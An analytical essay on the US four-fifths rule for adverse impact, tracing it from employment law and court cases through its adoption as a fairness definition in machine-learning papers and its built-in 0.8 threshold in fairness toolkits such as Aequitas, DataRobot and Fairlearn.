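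The four-fifths rule was the only numerical measure offered, and the court used two hypothetical policies to show how badly it could go wrong. In the first, a police department with 500 Black officers and 1,200 white officers dismisses 90 of the Black officers and none of the white ones. The department passes because 82% of Black officers keep their jobs, compared with 100% of white officers. In the second, a department with the same workforce gives a pay rise to 12 white officers (1%) and three Black officers (0.6%). It fails with a ratio of 0.6, although a random draw of 15 officers would include three or fewer Black officers about 31% of the time.

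The court had rejected a plaintiff's use of the rule in 1985, in a case with too few people to produce a statistically significant result. In *Jones* it rejected an employer's attempt to use the rule to rebut a significant result from a large sample. It still thought the ratio could guide agencies in choosing cases and help employers who do not want to run a fuller statistical analysis.

The officers had not yet won, because the First Circuit had sent the case back for the district court to consider the remaining two steps, as it recalled in a second opinion in 2016. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether melanin, the pigment in hair, makes hair bind more cocaine, and the department cited studies in which urine and blood tests showed similar racial differences. Neither point affected the first step of the case.

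The law on all three steps could soon change. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October 2026 that the Supreme Court is to hear a case on disparate-impact liability whose effects may extend to employment law.

### Why size still matters in large samples

With enough data, a significance test will find almost any difference significant. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women take a test, and 50% of the men and 49% of the women pass, the p-value is about eight in a million, yet the ratio of the pass rates is 0.98. The First Circuit gave the example of a coin that lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million tosses, which is a statistically significant difference from a fair coin.

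The best defence of the ratio that survives the statistical criticism is that a large enough employer will nearly always fail a significance test, because two real groups rarely have exactly the same selection rate. Raghavan and Kim accept that such tests can pick up small, idiosyncratic differences that may not warrant legal action, and cite a 2013 paper by Jacobs, Murphy and Silva subtitled "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad". The same problem affects vendors whose software screens hundreds of thousands of applicants.

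For this reason, some courts have considered how large the difference is. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found no disparate impact in a difference that was statistically significant but of "limited magnitude". The First Circuit responded in *Jones* that the law already protects employers from trivial claims. Few plaintiffs have enough data to prove a small difference, and those who do still face the other two steps. The last step, proving that an alternative would have less impact, is harder when the impact is already small.

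That answer is only partly satisfying, because the protection comes late. An employer with 200,000 applicants and a one-point gap would still have to pay for a legal defence and for evidence that its test was job-related. A minimum size for the gap would spare it those costs. But requiring a ratio below 0.8 would have ended the Boston case at the first step, before the officers had a chance to show that the hair test was unreliable.

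The large-sample argument supports setting a minimum size for the gap, but not 0.8 in particular. With 100,000 people in each group and a pass rate of 50% for men, a gap of less than half a percentage point, or a ratio of about 0.99, is already statistically significant. The four-fifths rule would still allow any ratio down to 0.8. If 41% of the women passed, the ratio would be 0.82 and 9,000 fewer women than men would pass, a difference few people would call trivial. The argument supports a limit of 0.95 or 0.9 equally well, and it gives no reason to use a ratio rather than a difference in percentage points.

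The 0.8 threshold was even looser in Boston. Black officers and cadets had 55 positive results in 4,222 tests. Given the white pass rate, they could have had as many as 853 without breaking the rule.

Murphy and Jacobs, in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, recommend measuring the size of a disparity with statistics that researchers already use, such as the percentage of variance explained, which here is the share of the variation in outcomes associated with group membership. They are right that large-scale cases need something besides a p-value. But race accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in the Boston results, because nearly everyone of either race passed. If courts required a minimum on this measure, the case could fail as easily as it did under the four-fifths rule, although Black officers and cadets were 4.7 times as likely to test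 positive.

### Confidence intervals for the ratio

An analyst can assess both the size of a disparity and the role of chance by putting a confidence interval around the ratio. Morris and Lobsenz proposed this for adverse impact in 2000. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true ratio in about 95% of samples. The interval narrows as the number of applicants grows.

One common way to calculate it uses the natural logarithm of the ratio. If the two selection rates are p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately

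√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)].

The analyst adds 1.96 standard errors to the logarithm of the ratio, subtracts the same amount from it, and converts both results back into ratios. For the larger of Raghavan and Kim's firms, the standard error is 0.25, which gives an interval from 0.41 to 1.09. The table shows intervals calculated the same way for the smaller firm, a firm ten times the size of the larger one, and the test with 200,000 candidates.

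| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.14 to 3.17 |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.41 to 1.09 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.67 | below 0.000001 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.000008 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with equal treatment. If it lies entirely below 0.8, as it does for the firm with 1,000 applicants of each sex, the disparity is very probably larger than the rule allows. The intervals in the first two rows include both 0.8 and 1, so these firms' results are too uncertain to support either conclusion. Reporting only the ratio of 0.67, or only that the result is "not significant", leaves out this uncertainty.

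The method also has problems with very small numbers. The formula cannot be used if one group has no successful applicants, and it is only a rough approximation for a firm with five recruits. *The Risk of Adverse Impact in Selections Based on a Test*, by De Corte and Lievens, avoids the approximation in the common case where an employer hires the top scorers on a test and already knows the average gap between the groups. It derives the exact distribution of the ratio, which the employer can use to calculate how likely the ratio is to fall below 0.8.

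A confidence interval for the ratio also doesn't settle whether to compare it with 1 or with 0.8. For the Boston pass rates, the interval runs from 0.986 to 0.993, assuming the tests are independent. The officers could have cited it because it excludes 1, and the department because it is well above 0.8.

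## The 2015 paper that turned the guideline into a definition

In December 2014, five computer scientists defined disparate impact using the 0.8 threshold in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014). That same year, the First Circuit refused to let a ratio above 0.8 decide the Boston case. The computer scientists wanted to check algorithms for bias even when the owner will not reveal how they work. They presented the paper at a data-mining conference in 2015.

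Their definition applies to a data set with three parts: a protected attribute X, each person's other attributes Y, and a yes-or-no outcome C, such as "will hire". X is 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority. The data set has disparate impact if

Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ τ = 0.8.

The left-hand side is the impact ratio, with the majority as the reference group. The opening example has a ratio of 0.74, so it has disparate impact under this definition.

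Feldman and colleagues caution that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that disparate impact is not itself illegal because an employer may be able to justify it, and that their definition ignores statistical significance. They are less careful in a later chart caption, which describes only ratios of at least 0.8 as "legal".

### Predicting the protected attribute

The paper's main idea is that an algorithm can't treat men and women very differently if the data it uses don't reveal who is a man and who is a woman. An auditor can test this without seeing the algorithm, by trying to predict sex from the other attributes.

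The measure of success is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups. It is 0 for a perfect predictor and 1/2 for a coin toss. According to the paper's central theorem, some selection rule based on the data would have disparate impact if and only if someone can predict the protected attribute with a balanced error rate of at most

1/2 − β/8,

where β is the selection rate for the minority.

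The proof starts with a crude guess that everyone an employer selects is a man and everyone it rejects is a woman. If the employer selects a share β of the women and a share π of the men, the guess is wrong for β of the women and 1 − π of the men, so the balanced error rate is (β + 1 − π)/2, or 1/2 − (π − β)/2. If the ratio β/π is 0.8 or less, then π is at least 1.25β and the gap π − β is at least β/4. The error rate is therefore at most 1/2 − β/8. If the employer selects 67% of the women and 90% of the men, the error rate is 38.5%, below the limit of 41.6%. For the other direction, the proof turns a predictor of sex into a hiring rule that selects everyone predicted to be a man.

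To certify a data set, the auditor trains a model to predict the protected attribute as well as possible. If the model's error rate is above the limit, Feldman and colleagues declare the data safe for any algorithm.

That guarantee is too broad, because the balanced error rate limits the gap in percentage points, not the ratio. If the best predictor has an error rate of 46%, no rule can select men and women at rates more than eight points apart. When 40% of women are selected (the β in the formula), the error threshold is 45%, so the data pass, and the lowest possible ratio is 40/48, or 0.83. But a more selective algorithm using the same data could select 5% of women and 13% of men, a ratio of 0.38. The certificate holds only for algorithms that select at least a share β of the minority group. The paper acknowledges that the bound becomes uninformative as β approaches zero.

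Few data sets with many features would pass in any case. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that features that are each only slightly correlated with a protected attribute can together predict it accurately. A browsing history, for example, can reveal a person's gender even though no single website does.

### Repairing the data

Feldman and colleagues propose a repair for data that fail the test. For each numerical attribute, it finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values. People keep their order within their group, but the groups' distributions become identical.

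The paper illustrates this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive a repaired score of 625. A partial repair moves each score only part of the way, so a halfway repair gives the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

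The repair also gives different scores to people who did equally well. A woman with 500 drops to 437.5, while a man with 500 rises to 625. Applying it requires knowing each applicant's sex. Raghavan and Kim report that such methods have seen limited use in hiring because developers worry that using demographic data this way would itself count as discrimination. Feldman and colleagues also saw this problem and cite *Ricci*, in which the Supreme Court held that a city had intentionally discriminated by discarding exam results because of their disparate impact.

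"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" tested both procedures on the exam results of the 118 firefighters in *Ricci*, on 1,000 German credit records and on a data set of 48,842 adults labelled by whether they earned more than $50,000. All three data sets initially had ratios below 0.8. Nearly all the versions of the data that passed the prediction test had ratios above 0.8, and the few exceptions were close to 0.8.

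The researchers measured the usefulness of the data as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the outcome. Full repair reduced it from about 74% to 72% on the income data, with sex as the protected attribute, and from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance, on the credit data. Repairing the income data for sex and race together reduced usefulness about as much as whichever of the two separate repairs reduced it more. In that test, however, the reported ratio was an average over white women, non-white men and non-white women, so one group could have been below 0.8 while the average was above it.

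In the credit data, the protected attribute was age, split at 25. So the first paper to use this definition already applied the 80% figure to lending and age, neither of which the 1978 sentence mentions.

### The ratio as a constraint on training

Feldman and colleagues change the data and leave the learning algorithm alone. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, published in its final form in 2017, instead limit the disparity while the model is learning. They turn the 80% rule into a "p%-rule" with an adjustable threshold. If P₀ and P₁ are the shares of two groups that a model places in the positive class, the rule is

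min(P₀/P₁, P₁/P₀) ≥ p/100.

At p = 80 this is the 0.8 to 1.25 band.

These models give each person a score d_θ(x), calculated from their attributes x with a set of weights θ, and select everyone whose score is zero or more. Training normally finds the weights that minimise a loss L(θ), which measures how badly the model predicts the recorded outcomes. Adding the p%-rule directly as a constraint makes this difficult. The ratio changes only when someone's score crosses zero, so most small changes to the weights have no effect on it and give the training algorithm no indication of which way to adjust them. The constraint is also non-convex, which makes the best solution hard to find.

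Zafar and colleagues therefore constrain something easier, the covariance between group membership and the score:

minimise L(θ)

subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) d_θ(xᵢ) ≤ c.

Here N is the number of people, zᵢ is 0 or 1 depending on person i's group, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and c is the most covariance the developer will tolerate. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, the score is θᵀxᵢ (a weighted sum of the attributes) and the loss is −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), where yᵢ is the recorded outcome. The method uses group membership only during training, so the trained model doesn't use an applicant's sex to make decisions.

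The covariance equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the difference between the two groups' average scores, so the constraint limits that difference but can still allow a large gap in selection rates. Suppose 90% of men score +1 and 10% score −9, while half the women score +1 and half −1. Both averages and the covariance are zero, but the model selects 90% of men and 50% of women, a ratio of 0.56. Zafar and colleagues say they observed the link between the covariance and the ratio only empirically. In their experiments a smaller c went with a higher ratio, but there is no formula for the value of c that produces a ratio of 80%.

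The paper's second version reverses the problem by minimising the size of the covariance, subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ)L(θ*), where θ* is the set of weights from ordinary training and γ is the extra loss the business will accept. It is presented as a way to satisfy the "business necessity" part of disparate impact law. This is a loose translation, because an employer in court has to show that its practice is related to the job, not that it reproduces past decisions accurately.

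### What changed between the regulation and the definition

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* compares the 1978 sentence with Feldman and colleagues' definition step by step.

| 1978 guidance | 2015 definition |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies will generally regard a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio is disparate impact |
| Selection for employment | Any positive outcome |
| Any race, sex or ethnic group | Any protected attribute with two values |
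| Compared with the group with the highest rate | Compared with the majority group |

The first change removes the agencies, the word "generally" and every step that follows a low ratio, including the employer's chance to justify its test. Watkins and Chen consider this change an error. Feldman and colleagues do mention business necessity, which softens the criticism, but their formula doesn't include it.

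Watkins and Chen accept the second change as a valid generalisation, provided that the positive outcome is something people want. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* applies the rule to an outcome people don't want. It audits COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and counts a medium or high risk score as the positive outcome. Black defendants received such scores 1.81 times as often as others, and COMPAS passed because 1.81 is greater than 0.8. The authors noticed this odd result and explained it. If they had counted low scores as positive, the ratio would have been about 0.6.

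The remaining two changes can reverse the verdict on an ordinary employer. Suppose the following people apply for jobs:

- 600 white applicants, of whom the employer hires 300 (50%)
- 100 Asian applicants, of whom it hires 60 (60%)
- 100 Black applicants, of whom it hires 42 (42%)

The 1978 guidance compares Black applicants with Asian applicants, who have the highest hiring rate. The ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, which is a warning sign. The 2015 definition compares them with the majority group, white applicants, and the ratio is 42/50, or 0.84, which passes. If the analyst also reduces race to white and non-white, the employer hires 102 of 200 non-white applicants, or 51%, and the ratio rises to 1.02. Feldman and colleagues recommend comparing each minority group with the majority separately, which would avoid combining them, but in their test on the *Ricci* data they combined Black and Hispanic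 candidates.

The definition also doesn't cover disadvantage to the majority. If this employer hired 45% of white applicants, the white hiring rate would be 0.75 of the Asian rate, which is a warning sign under the 1978 guidance. The 2015 ratio for Asian applicants would be 60/45, or 1.33, which is above the 0.8 threshold and would not be flagged.

Watkins and Chen suggest two repairs. With two groups, the analyst should check whether the ratio of their rates falls between 0.8 and 1.25 (the paper misprints the upper limit as 1/(1 − τ), which would be 5). With more groups, the analyst should divide the lowest rate by the highest. These repairs would bring the arithmetic closer to the 1978 text but would not restore the legal process around it, so Watkins and Chen also ask researchers to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact".

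### The ratio as a design target

Even a faithful formula would work differently as a design target. Raghavan and Kim point out that courts apply statistical tests to decisions that an employer has already made about real applicants. A developer who builds the four-fifths rule into training instead tells the algorithm to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. The algorithm will then meet the constraint in whatever way loses the least accuracy, whether or not that helps anyone.

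Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, credit Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan with the observation that a firm can meet a requirement of equal selection rates by picking qualified people from one group and random people from another. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and 80 of each are qualified. The firm's data are good at identifying qualified men but contain no useful information about which women are qualified.

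| Model | Men selected | Of whom qualified | Women selected | Of whom qualified | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 75 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most accurate with a ratio of at least 0.8 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 24 | 0.80 |
| Better data on women | 75 | 70 | 60 | 56 | 0.80 |

Without a constraint, the most accurate model rejects every woman, because any given woman is more likely to be unqualified than qualified. With the constraint, it has to select 60 women. It can't tell which women are qualified, so its choice is no better than random, and on average 24 of the 60 will be qualified. It rejects 56 qualified women and only ten qualified men. A year later, women will look worse at the job in the firm's records.

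The third model is much better for qualified women and for the firm, but its ratio is the same. An investigator who saw the first model's ratio of zero would ask the firm to justify its method, and the firm might then collect better data. If the ratio is built into training, the investigator no longer sees a low ratio, even though the cause of it remains.

A model can also improve its ratio without selecting anyone new. In one of Zafar and colleagues' experiments, models predicted which customers would subscribe to a bank deposit, and the protected group was people aged 25 to 60. The constrained models improved the ratio only by reclassifying younger and older customers as non-subscribers, because this reduced accuracy less than classifying more people aged 25 to 60 as subscribers.

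Developers can also change the test data instead of the model. Suppose a model selects 50% of the men in a test set and 35% of the women (70 of 200), a ratio of 0.70. If the developer adds 40 highly qualified women to the test set and the model selects them all, the women's rate rises to 46% (110 of 240) and the ratio to 0.92, but the model still treats real applicants the same way. Raghavan and Kim add that even honestly chosen test data can't solve the problem entirely, because a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with applicants in Atlanta.

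They object to automating the decision to adjust or replace a selection test, not to all use of the ratio before the test goes live. Industrial psychologists have long checked the ratio alongside other evidence when making that decision. At the design stage, a developer usually has data on how people actually performed, and can compare the model's accuracy for men and women. In the example, that comparison would immediately reveal the problem with the second model.

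### The case for a computable definition

Feldman and colleagues had good reasons to want a formula. The guideline describes what agencies will "generally" regard as evidence, which is too vague for an algorithm to optimise or for researchers to prove theorems about. With a precise definition, they could test data without access to a company's software, measure how much accuracy is lost in a repair and compare their method with earlier ones. Their definition also depends only on outcomes, so a developer can't satisfy it just by deleting the column for race or sex.

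Ignoring who is truly qualified can also be an advantage. If a firm's past managers underrated women, its performance records will be biased, and so will any comparison of accuracy based on them. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that a comparison of selection rates is unaffected. Zafar and colleagues defend the p%-rule for the same reason, but say it may mislead where reliable records of the right decision exist. The rule can also prompt developers to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

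These arguments support having a computable ratio, but not a threshold of 0.8. The threshold in the theorem is 1/2 − β(1/τ − 1)/2 for any τ, so setting τ to 0.9 gives 1/2 − β/18. The p in the p%-rule is adjustable too. Feldman and colleagues took 0.8 from the EEOC, and Zafar and colleagues took it from Biddle's handbook, the book with the story of the compromise between 70% and 90%. Neither paper gives its own reason for choosing 0.8.

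A research benchmark doesn't need legal force, and some recent work explicitly uses 0.8 without claiming any. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies it to criminal justice, healthcare and education as a "general fairness-research convention rather than a compliance test". For lending, the paper notes that US credit law has not adopted the four-fifths rule and uses 0.8 as a rule of thumb. These descriptions are accurate, and there is a modest reason to keep the convention, since a shared threshold at least makes studies comparable.

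*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites both the 1978 guidelines and Feldman and colleagues for a minimum ratio of 0.80 in shortlisting, then extends the same limit "by analogy" to two measures of ranking quality. The agencies chose 80% to decide which gaps in hiring were worth investigating, so it is no guide to how good a ranking should be.

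## Fairness toolkits: which adopted the 80% threshold and which refused

Fairness toolkits calculate the ratios used to test a model for bias and often mark each one as a pass or a fail. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven toolkits in February 2022, and six of them suggested an 80% threshold. The exception, Microsoft's Fairlearn, had about 392,000 downloads, more than the other three open-source toolkits in the survey combined.

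### Open-source tools with 0.8 built in

Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, applies the threshold to more measures than any other tool described here. *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness* (Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson, 2018) sets it to 0.8 and uses it for ten measures, including the selection rate, the false positive and false negative rates, and precision. For each measure, the toolkit divides a group's figure by the reference group's and marks the result as fair if it is between 0.8 and 1.25. According to Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, the report marks the whole model as unfair if any single result is unfair.

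One of the ten measures makes that verdict very hard to avoid. It compares the number of people selected from each group, regardless of group size. Suppose a model selects half of 1,000 white applicants and half of 300 Black applicants. The selection rates are equal, but the ratio of the numbers selected is 150/500, or 0.30, so the model fails. No model can pass on both rates and numbers if a group is less than 64% (0.8 divided by 1.25) as large as the reference group. Aequitas' sample report shows a model that passes on selection rates and fails on numbers for many racial groups. Users can leave this measure out. The 2024 release, *Aequitas Flow*, also lets developers train fairer models in the package they use for auditing.

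IBM's AI Fairness 360 suggests the 0.8 to 1.25 band in a tutorial on medical spending. In AIF 360's example, a data scientist builds a model that scores people on how much healthcare they use. The test is

1 − min(DI, 1/DI) < 0.2,

where DI is the impact ratio. A ratio of 0.74 gives 0.26 and fails, and so does its reciprocal, 1.35.

The hiring-software company pymetrics released *audit-AI* in 2018. The toolkit follows the 1978 guidance more closely, because it uses the highest pass rate as the denominator and adds tests of statistical significance. In the company's example, a model assesses 1,000 people from each of four racial and ethnic groups, and between 240 and 270 in each group pass. The ratio of the lowest pass rate to the highest is 240/270, or 0.89, and the differences are not statistically significant, so the model passes both checks.

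But pymetrics also describes the four-fifths rule as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although the agencies had said expressly that it was not a legal definition. The company also offers the tool for models of credit scores, reoffending and home loans. It acknowledges that the right threshold depends on the field, but gives figures only for hiring. At the launch, its lead data scientist told VentureBeat that the tool could take the output of "virtually any machine learning technique" (*Pymetrics open sources Audit AI, an algorithm bias detection tool*).

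In ResponsibleML's *What is new in fairmodels?*, a developer of *fairmodels*, a package for the programming language R, explains the choice of 0.8. The developer imagines a bank that approves 65% of loan applicants from one town and 55% from another whose residents are identical, then asks whether this is discrimination and whether 40% or 20% would be. The developer thought any boundary would be arbitrary, looked for an official one and found only the four-fifths rule. Lawyers in Poland and elsewhere in Europe knew of no European equivalent. With a limit of 0.8, the bank passes at 55% (a ratio of 0.85) and fails at 40% (0.62).

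The developer then switched the package from comparing groups by differences to comparing them by ratios. The change log in CRAN's *fairmodels 1.2.2* describes the switch as "adhering to four-fifths (80%) rule". The developer was reluctant to give up "elegant differences", though ratios made gaps between very low rates easier to see. Normally an analyst would choose a measure and then decide how large a gap to tolerate, but here the developer chose the measure to fit an existing threshold. The November 2025 version of *fairmodels* still uses 0.8 as its default threshold.

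A related Python package, dalex, uses the same band to give one of three verdicts. Wiśniewski explains in *How to easily check if your Machine Learning model is fair?* that dalex checks five measures: the selection rate, accuracy, precision, and the true and false positive rates. If every ratio is inside the band, dalex reports that the model is fair on these measures. If one measure fails, the model "cannot be automatically approved", and if two or more fail, it is "not fair". In his example with German credit data, the false positive rate for older women is 0.77 times the rate for older men. The model therefore fails on one measure, and Wiśniewski leaves the final decision to the user.

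### Commercial platforms

H2O.ai's Driverless AI also sets default limits of 0.8 and 1.25. *Disparate Impact Analysis*, a tutorial for the product, tests a model that predicts which of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan will default. The model wrongly labels women as defaulters 0.76 times as often as men, which is below the lower limit. The tutorial first treats this as adverse impact on women and describes the model as fair only to men. Later it notes that a lower chance of being labelled a defaulter can benefit women. The later reading is better, because a wrong label could lead a lender to turn down a sound borrower. *Risk Assessment Tools in the World of AI*, also from H2O.ai, teaches the same kind of analysis for predicting whether people will be arrested again.

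H2O.ai's staff have expressed doubts about the threshold. Hall (2019), in a notebook written with the H2O.ai team, warns that this kind of analysis "relies heavily on user-defined thresholds". Watkins and Chen also quote an H2O.ai paper that acknowledges it is unclear whether 80% is relevant to measures other than the impact ratio.

DataRobot offers eight fairness measures and sets a default threshold of 0.8 for all of them. Its *Bias and Fairness reference* cites the 1978 guidance only for selection rates. The company tells users that interviewing 80% of men and 40% of women "violates this law", the same overstatement pymetrics makes. DataRobot also applies 0.8 to the number of people selected, so an employer who hired every applicant in its example, 70 men and 30 women, would fail with a ratio of 0.43.

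DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness* includes a questionnaire to help users choose a measure but offers no similar help with the threshold. According to *Set up fairness monitoring*, the platform labels a deployed model "At Risk" or "Failing" depending on how many protected attributes fall below the threshold.

IBM uses two acceptable ranges for the ratio in AutoAI, a product that builds models automatically. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* classes a model as biased if the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.25. A model that approves 80% of men's insurance claims and 60% of women's has a ratio of 0.75, so it fails. But if the user asks AutoAI to optimise for fairness as well as accuracy, the acceptable range is 0.9 to 1.11. A model with a ratio of 0.85 passes the fairness test but loses points in the optimisation. IBM gives no reason for the difference.

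IBM's monitoring service lets users set their own threshold, and *Configuring fairness evaluations* uses 80% as its example. But the score may not be an ordinary impact ratio. *Calculating fairness* describes a version in which the software copies every woman's record with the sex changed to male, does the reverse for every man, and runs the model on the copies too. Both groups then contain the same people apart from their sex, so a model that ignored sex would score 100%, even if it approved far fewer of the real women because of their jobs or incomes. This version detects whether the model responds to sex itself, while the 1978 ratio compares actual outcomes for men and women.

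Some tools use a stricter standard. Seldonian ML, a toolkit from the University of Massachusetts, uses a threshold of 0.9 in a tutorial on credit risk. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* gives an example in which a model grants loans to 60% of middle-aged people and 50% of other age groups. Amazon describes this as an adverse impact, although the ratio of 0.83 would pass the four-fifths rule.

The table compares the tools in the 2022 survey, apart from one mortgage product, with the others that preset 0.8.

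| Tool | What the threshold applies to | Threshold | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Ten measures | 0.8 to 1.25 | In line with the 80% rule |
| AIF 360 tutorial | Selection rate | 0.8 to 1.25 | "Typically desired" |
| pymetrics audit-AI | Pass rate | 0.8 | EEOC "legal requirement" |
| *fairmodels* and dalex | Five measures | 0.8 to 1.25 | The only known threshold |
| H2O.ai Driverless AI | Selection rate, accuracy and error rates | 0.8 to 1.25 | The "established four-fifths rule" |
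| DataRobot | Any of eight measures | 0.8 | 1978 guidance, for selection rates only |
| IBM AutoAI | Selection rate | 0.8 to 1.25 | The threshold is "typically" 0.8 |
| Salesforce Einstein (2022) | Selection rate | 0.8 | None reported in the survey |
| Fairlearn | Selection rate and error rates | None | Rejects the rule outside US employment law |

None of the reasons concerns the consequences of a 20% gap in the decision the model is making.

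### Fairlearn's refusal

Fairlearn divides the lowest selection rate by the highest and leaves the user to interpret the result. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper introducing the toolkit, states that nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee that it is fair, so the goal is to reduce harm as much as possible. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* avoids "protected attribute", a term from discrimination law, because the developers wanted to cover a wider range of settings.

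Fairlearn's current documentation has a section called "The Four Fifths Rule: Often Misapplied". Its developers argue that an assessment should start from the harms people may suffer and then work back to the model, whereas the ratio describes only one model on one set of data. They worry that a passing ratio will give firms "an unjustified feeling of legal invulnerability". They also point out that passing does not remove the legal risk even in US employment law, and that a lawful decision can still be unfair.

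They most strongly criticise using the rule outside US federal employment law, where they write that it "has no validity". They say this use falls into the "portability trap", the mistake of assuming that a solution designed for one setting will work in another. They also call it an "indefensible example of epistemic trespassing", meaning that experts in one field are passing judgement in another without learning its subtleties.

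Fairlearn gives an example of how a single ratio can hide the source of a gap. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of male than female applicants to graduate study. But when researchers looked at 85 departments separately, they found bias against women in only four and against men in six. Women had tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into.

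The documentation also warns that checking more groups makes it more likely that one will fail by chance. This is a problem for any report that requires every check to pass. An audit of five groups on six measures contains 30 checks. If each had a 5% chance of failing by accident, independently of the others, at least one would fail 79% of the time. Real checks overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

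The 1978 guidance covers only employment decisions, so the 0.8 threshold has "no validity" elsewhere in the sense that it has no authority there. A hospital or a lender might still have good reasons to use 0.8 as its limit, but those reasons would have to come from its own field.

Some people have applied a threshold to Fairlearn's results even though Fairlearn doesn't suggest one. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a suggested threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% from AI Fairness 360. This was probably before Fairlearn published its warning, which cites Watkins and Chen's work. Zero to AI, an online course, calculates Fairlearn's ratio and passes the model if the result is between 0.8 and 1.25. The upper limit has no effect, because Fairlearn's ratio never exceeds 1. The band probably came from another source and wasn't adapted to Fairlearn.

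### Why the number spreads

A report that labels a model "fair" or "unfair" needs a cut-off, and nearly every model would fail if the cut-off were exact equality. Wiśniewski argues that requiring a ratio of exactly 1 would be pointless because a model with a ratio of 0.99 would fail. Fairlearn doesn't need a threshold because it returns a number without classifying the model as fair or unfair.

Toolkit makers who needed a cut-off adopted one that came from the law, and most of them cite the rule by name. Some present it as a requirement. Fiddler, a model-monitoring company, tells users that under the rule the ratio "has to be greater than 80%". ExFairness, a newer library described on HexDocs, lists the "EEOC 80% rule for legal compliance" among its features. The *fairmodels* developer knew that the rule was American and that Europe had nothing similar, but adopted it because there was no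 other official number to use.

There is less evidence that people copy 0.8 from toolkits. Watkins and Chen's data scientist is a clear case, and the online course is a probable one. There is also some evidence that users are taught to accept defaults. IBM's *Monitor AI*, a workshop exercise about predicting which customers will leave a company, tells participants to keep disparate impact as the measure and "leave the default values".

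These few cases suggest that presets help spread the 80% threshold, but they don't show by how much. Watkins and Chen concede that it is hard to show that the 2015 paper caused toolkits to adopt the threshold. The *fairmodels* developer described finding the rule by searching for an official limit, so some tools may agree because their developers searched separately and found the same EEOC document.

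### The case for a shared default

Toolkit users don't have to keep the 0.8 default. H2O.ai encourages them to follow their organisation's own guidance, and the *fairmodels* manual tells them to adjust the threshold to their needs. This helps organisations that already have a figure in mind, but those that don't are the most likely to rely on the default, and the manuals offer them little help in choosing a better one.

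Aequitas and dalex also apply a single threshold setting to every measure. A hospital that wanted a limit of 0.8 for the share of patients flagged and 0.95 for the true positive rate would have to run the audit twice. This is a design choice, as IBM lets users set a separate threshold for each measure when they evaluate prompts for language models. SolasAI, another tool for measuring disparities, uses thresholds of both statistical and practical significance to decide whether a gap warrants further review, which is closer to what the agencies wanted in 1978 than a verdict of "fair" or "unfair".

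A shared default can also be defended as making reports comparable, but only if the tools calculate the same thing. Aequitas can compare every group with white applicants, while DataRobot and audit-AI compare each group with the one that has the highest rate. The earlier employer's ratio for Black applicants was 0.84 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, so it would pass with Aequitas set this way and fail with the other two. DataRobot also warns users not to compare scores based on different measures or different data. When two reports use the same calculation, readers can compare a ratio of 0.83 with one of 0.91 without any threshold.

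The makers' best argument is that users who choose their own threshold may choose a convenient one. A lender with a ratio of 0.76 could set the limit at 0.75 and announce that its model had passed. In H2O.ai's tutorial, a model labels women as defaulters 0.83 times as often as men, which passes at 0.8 but fails when the tutorial raises the limit to 0.9. A user could just as easily lower the limit to turn a fail into a pass.

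A default that anyone can change doesn't stop users from picking a convenient threshold, so toolkit makers can't offer full flexibility and also fully protect against such choices. Even a fixed 0.8 would leave users free to pick the measure, reference group and outcome that suit them. Toolkits would be more effective if they made users commit to all three, and to a threshold with a written reason, before seeing any results. The clinical leaders in the cancer study agreed on their band in advance, and a toolkit could require the same by withholding the ratios until the user has recorded these choices.

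## False positives, false negatives and precision: does a 20% tolerance keep its meaning?

By default, Aequitas applies one threshold to ten measures, which makes sense only if a 20% difference means much the same thing for each. With error rates it often doesn't. Suppose a screening model finds 95% of the cancers in one group of patients and 80% in another. The ratio of these true positive rates is 0.84, so the model passes. But the same results mean that it misses 5% of the cancers in one group and 20% in the other. The ratio of these false negative rates is 4, far above the upper limit of 1.25, so it fails on this measure.

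### A rate and its complement

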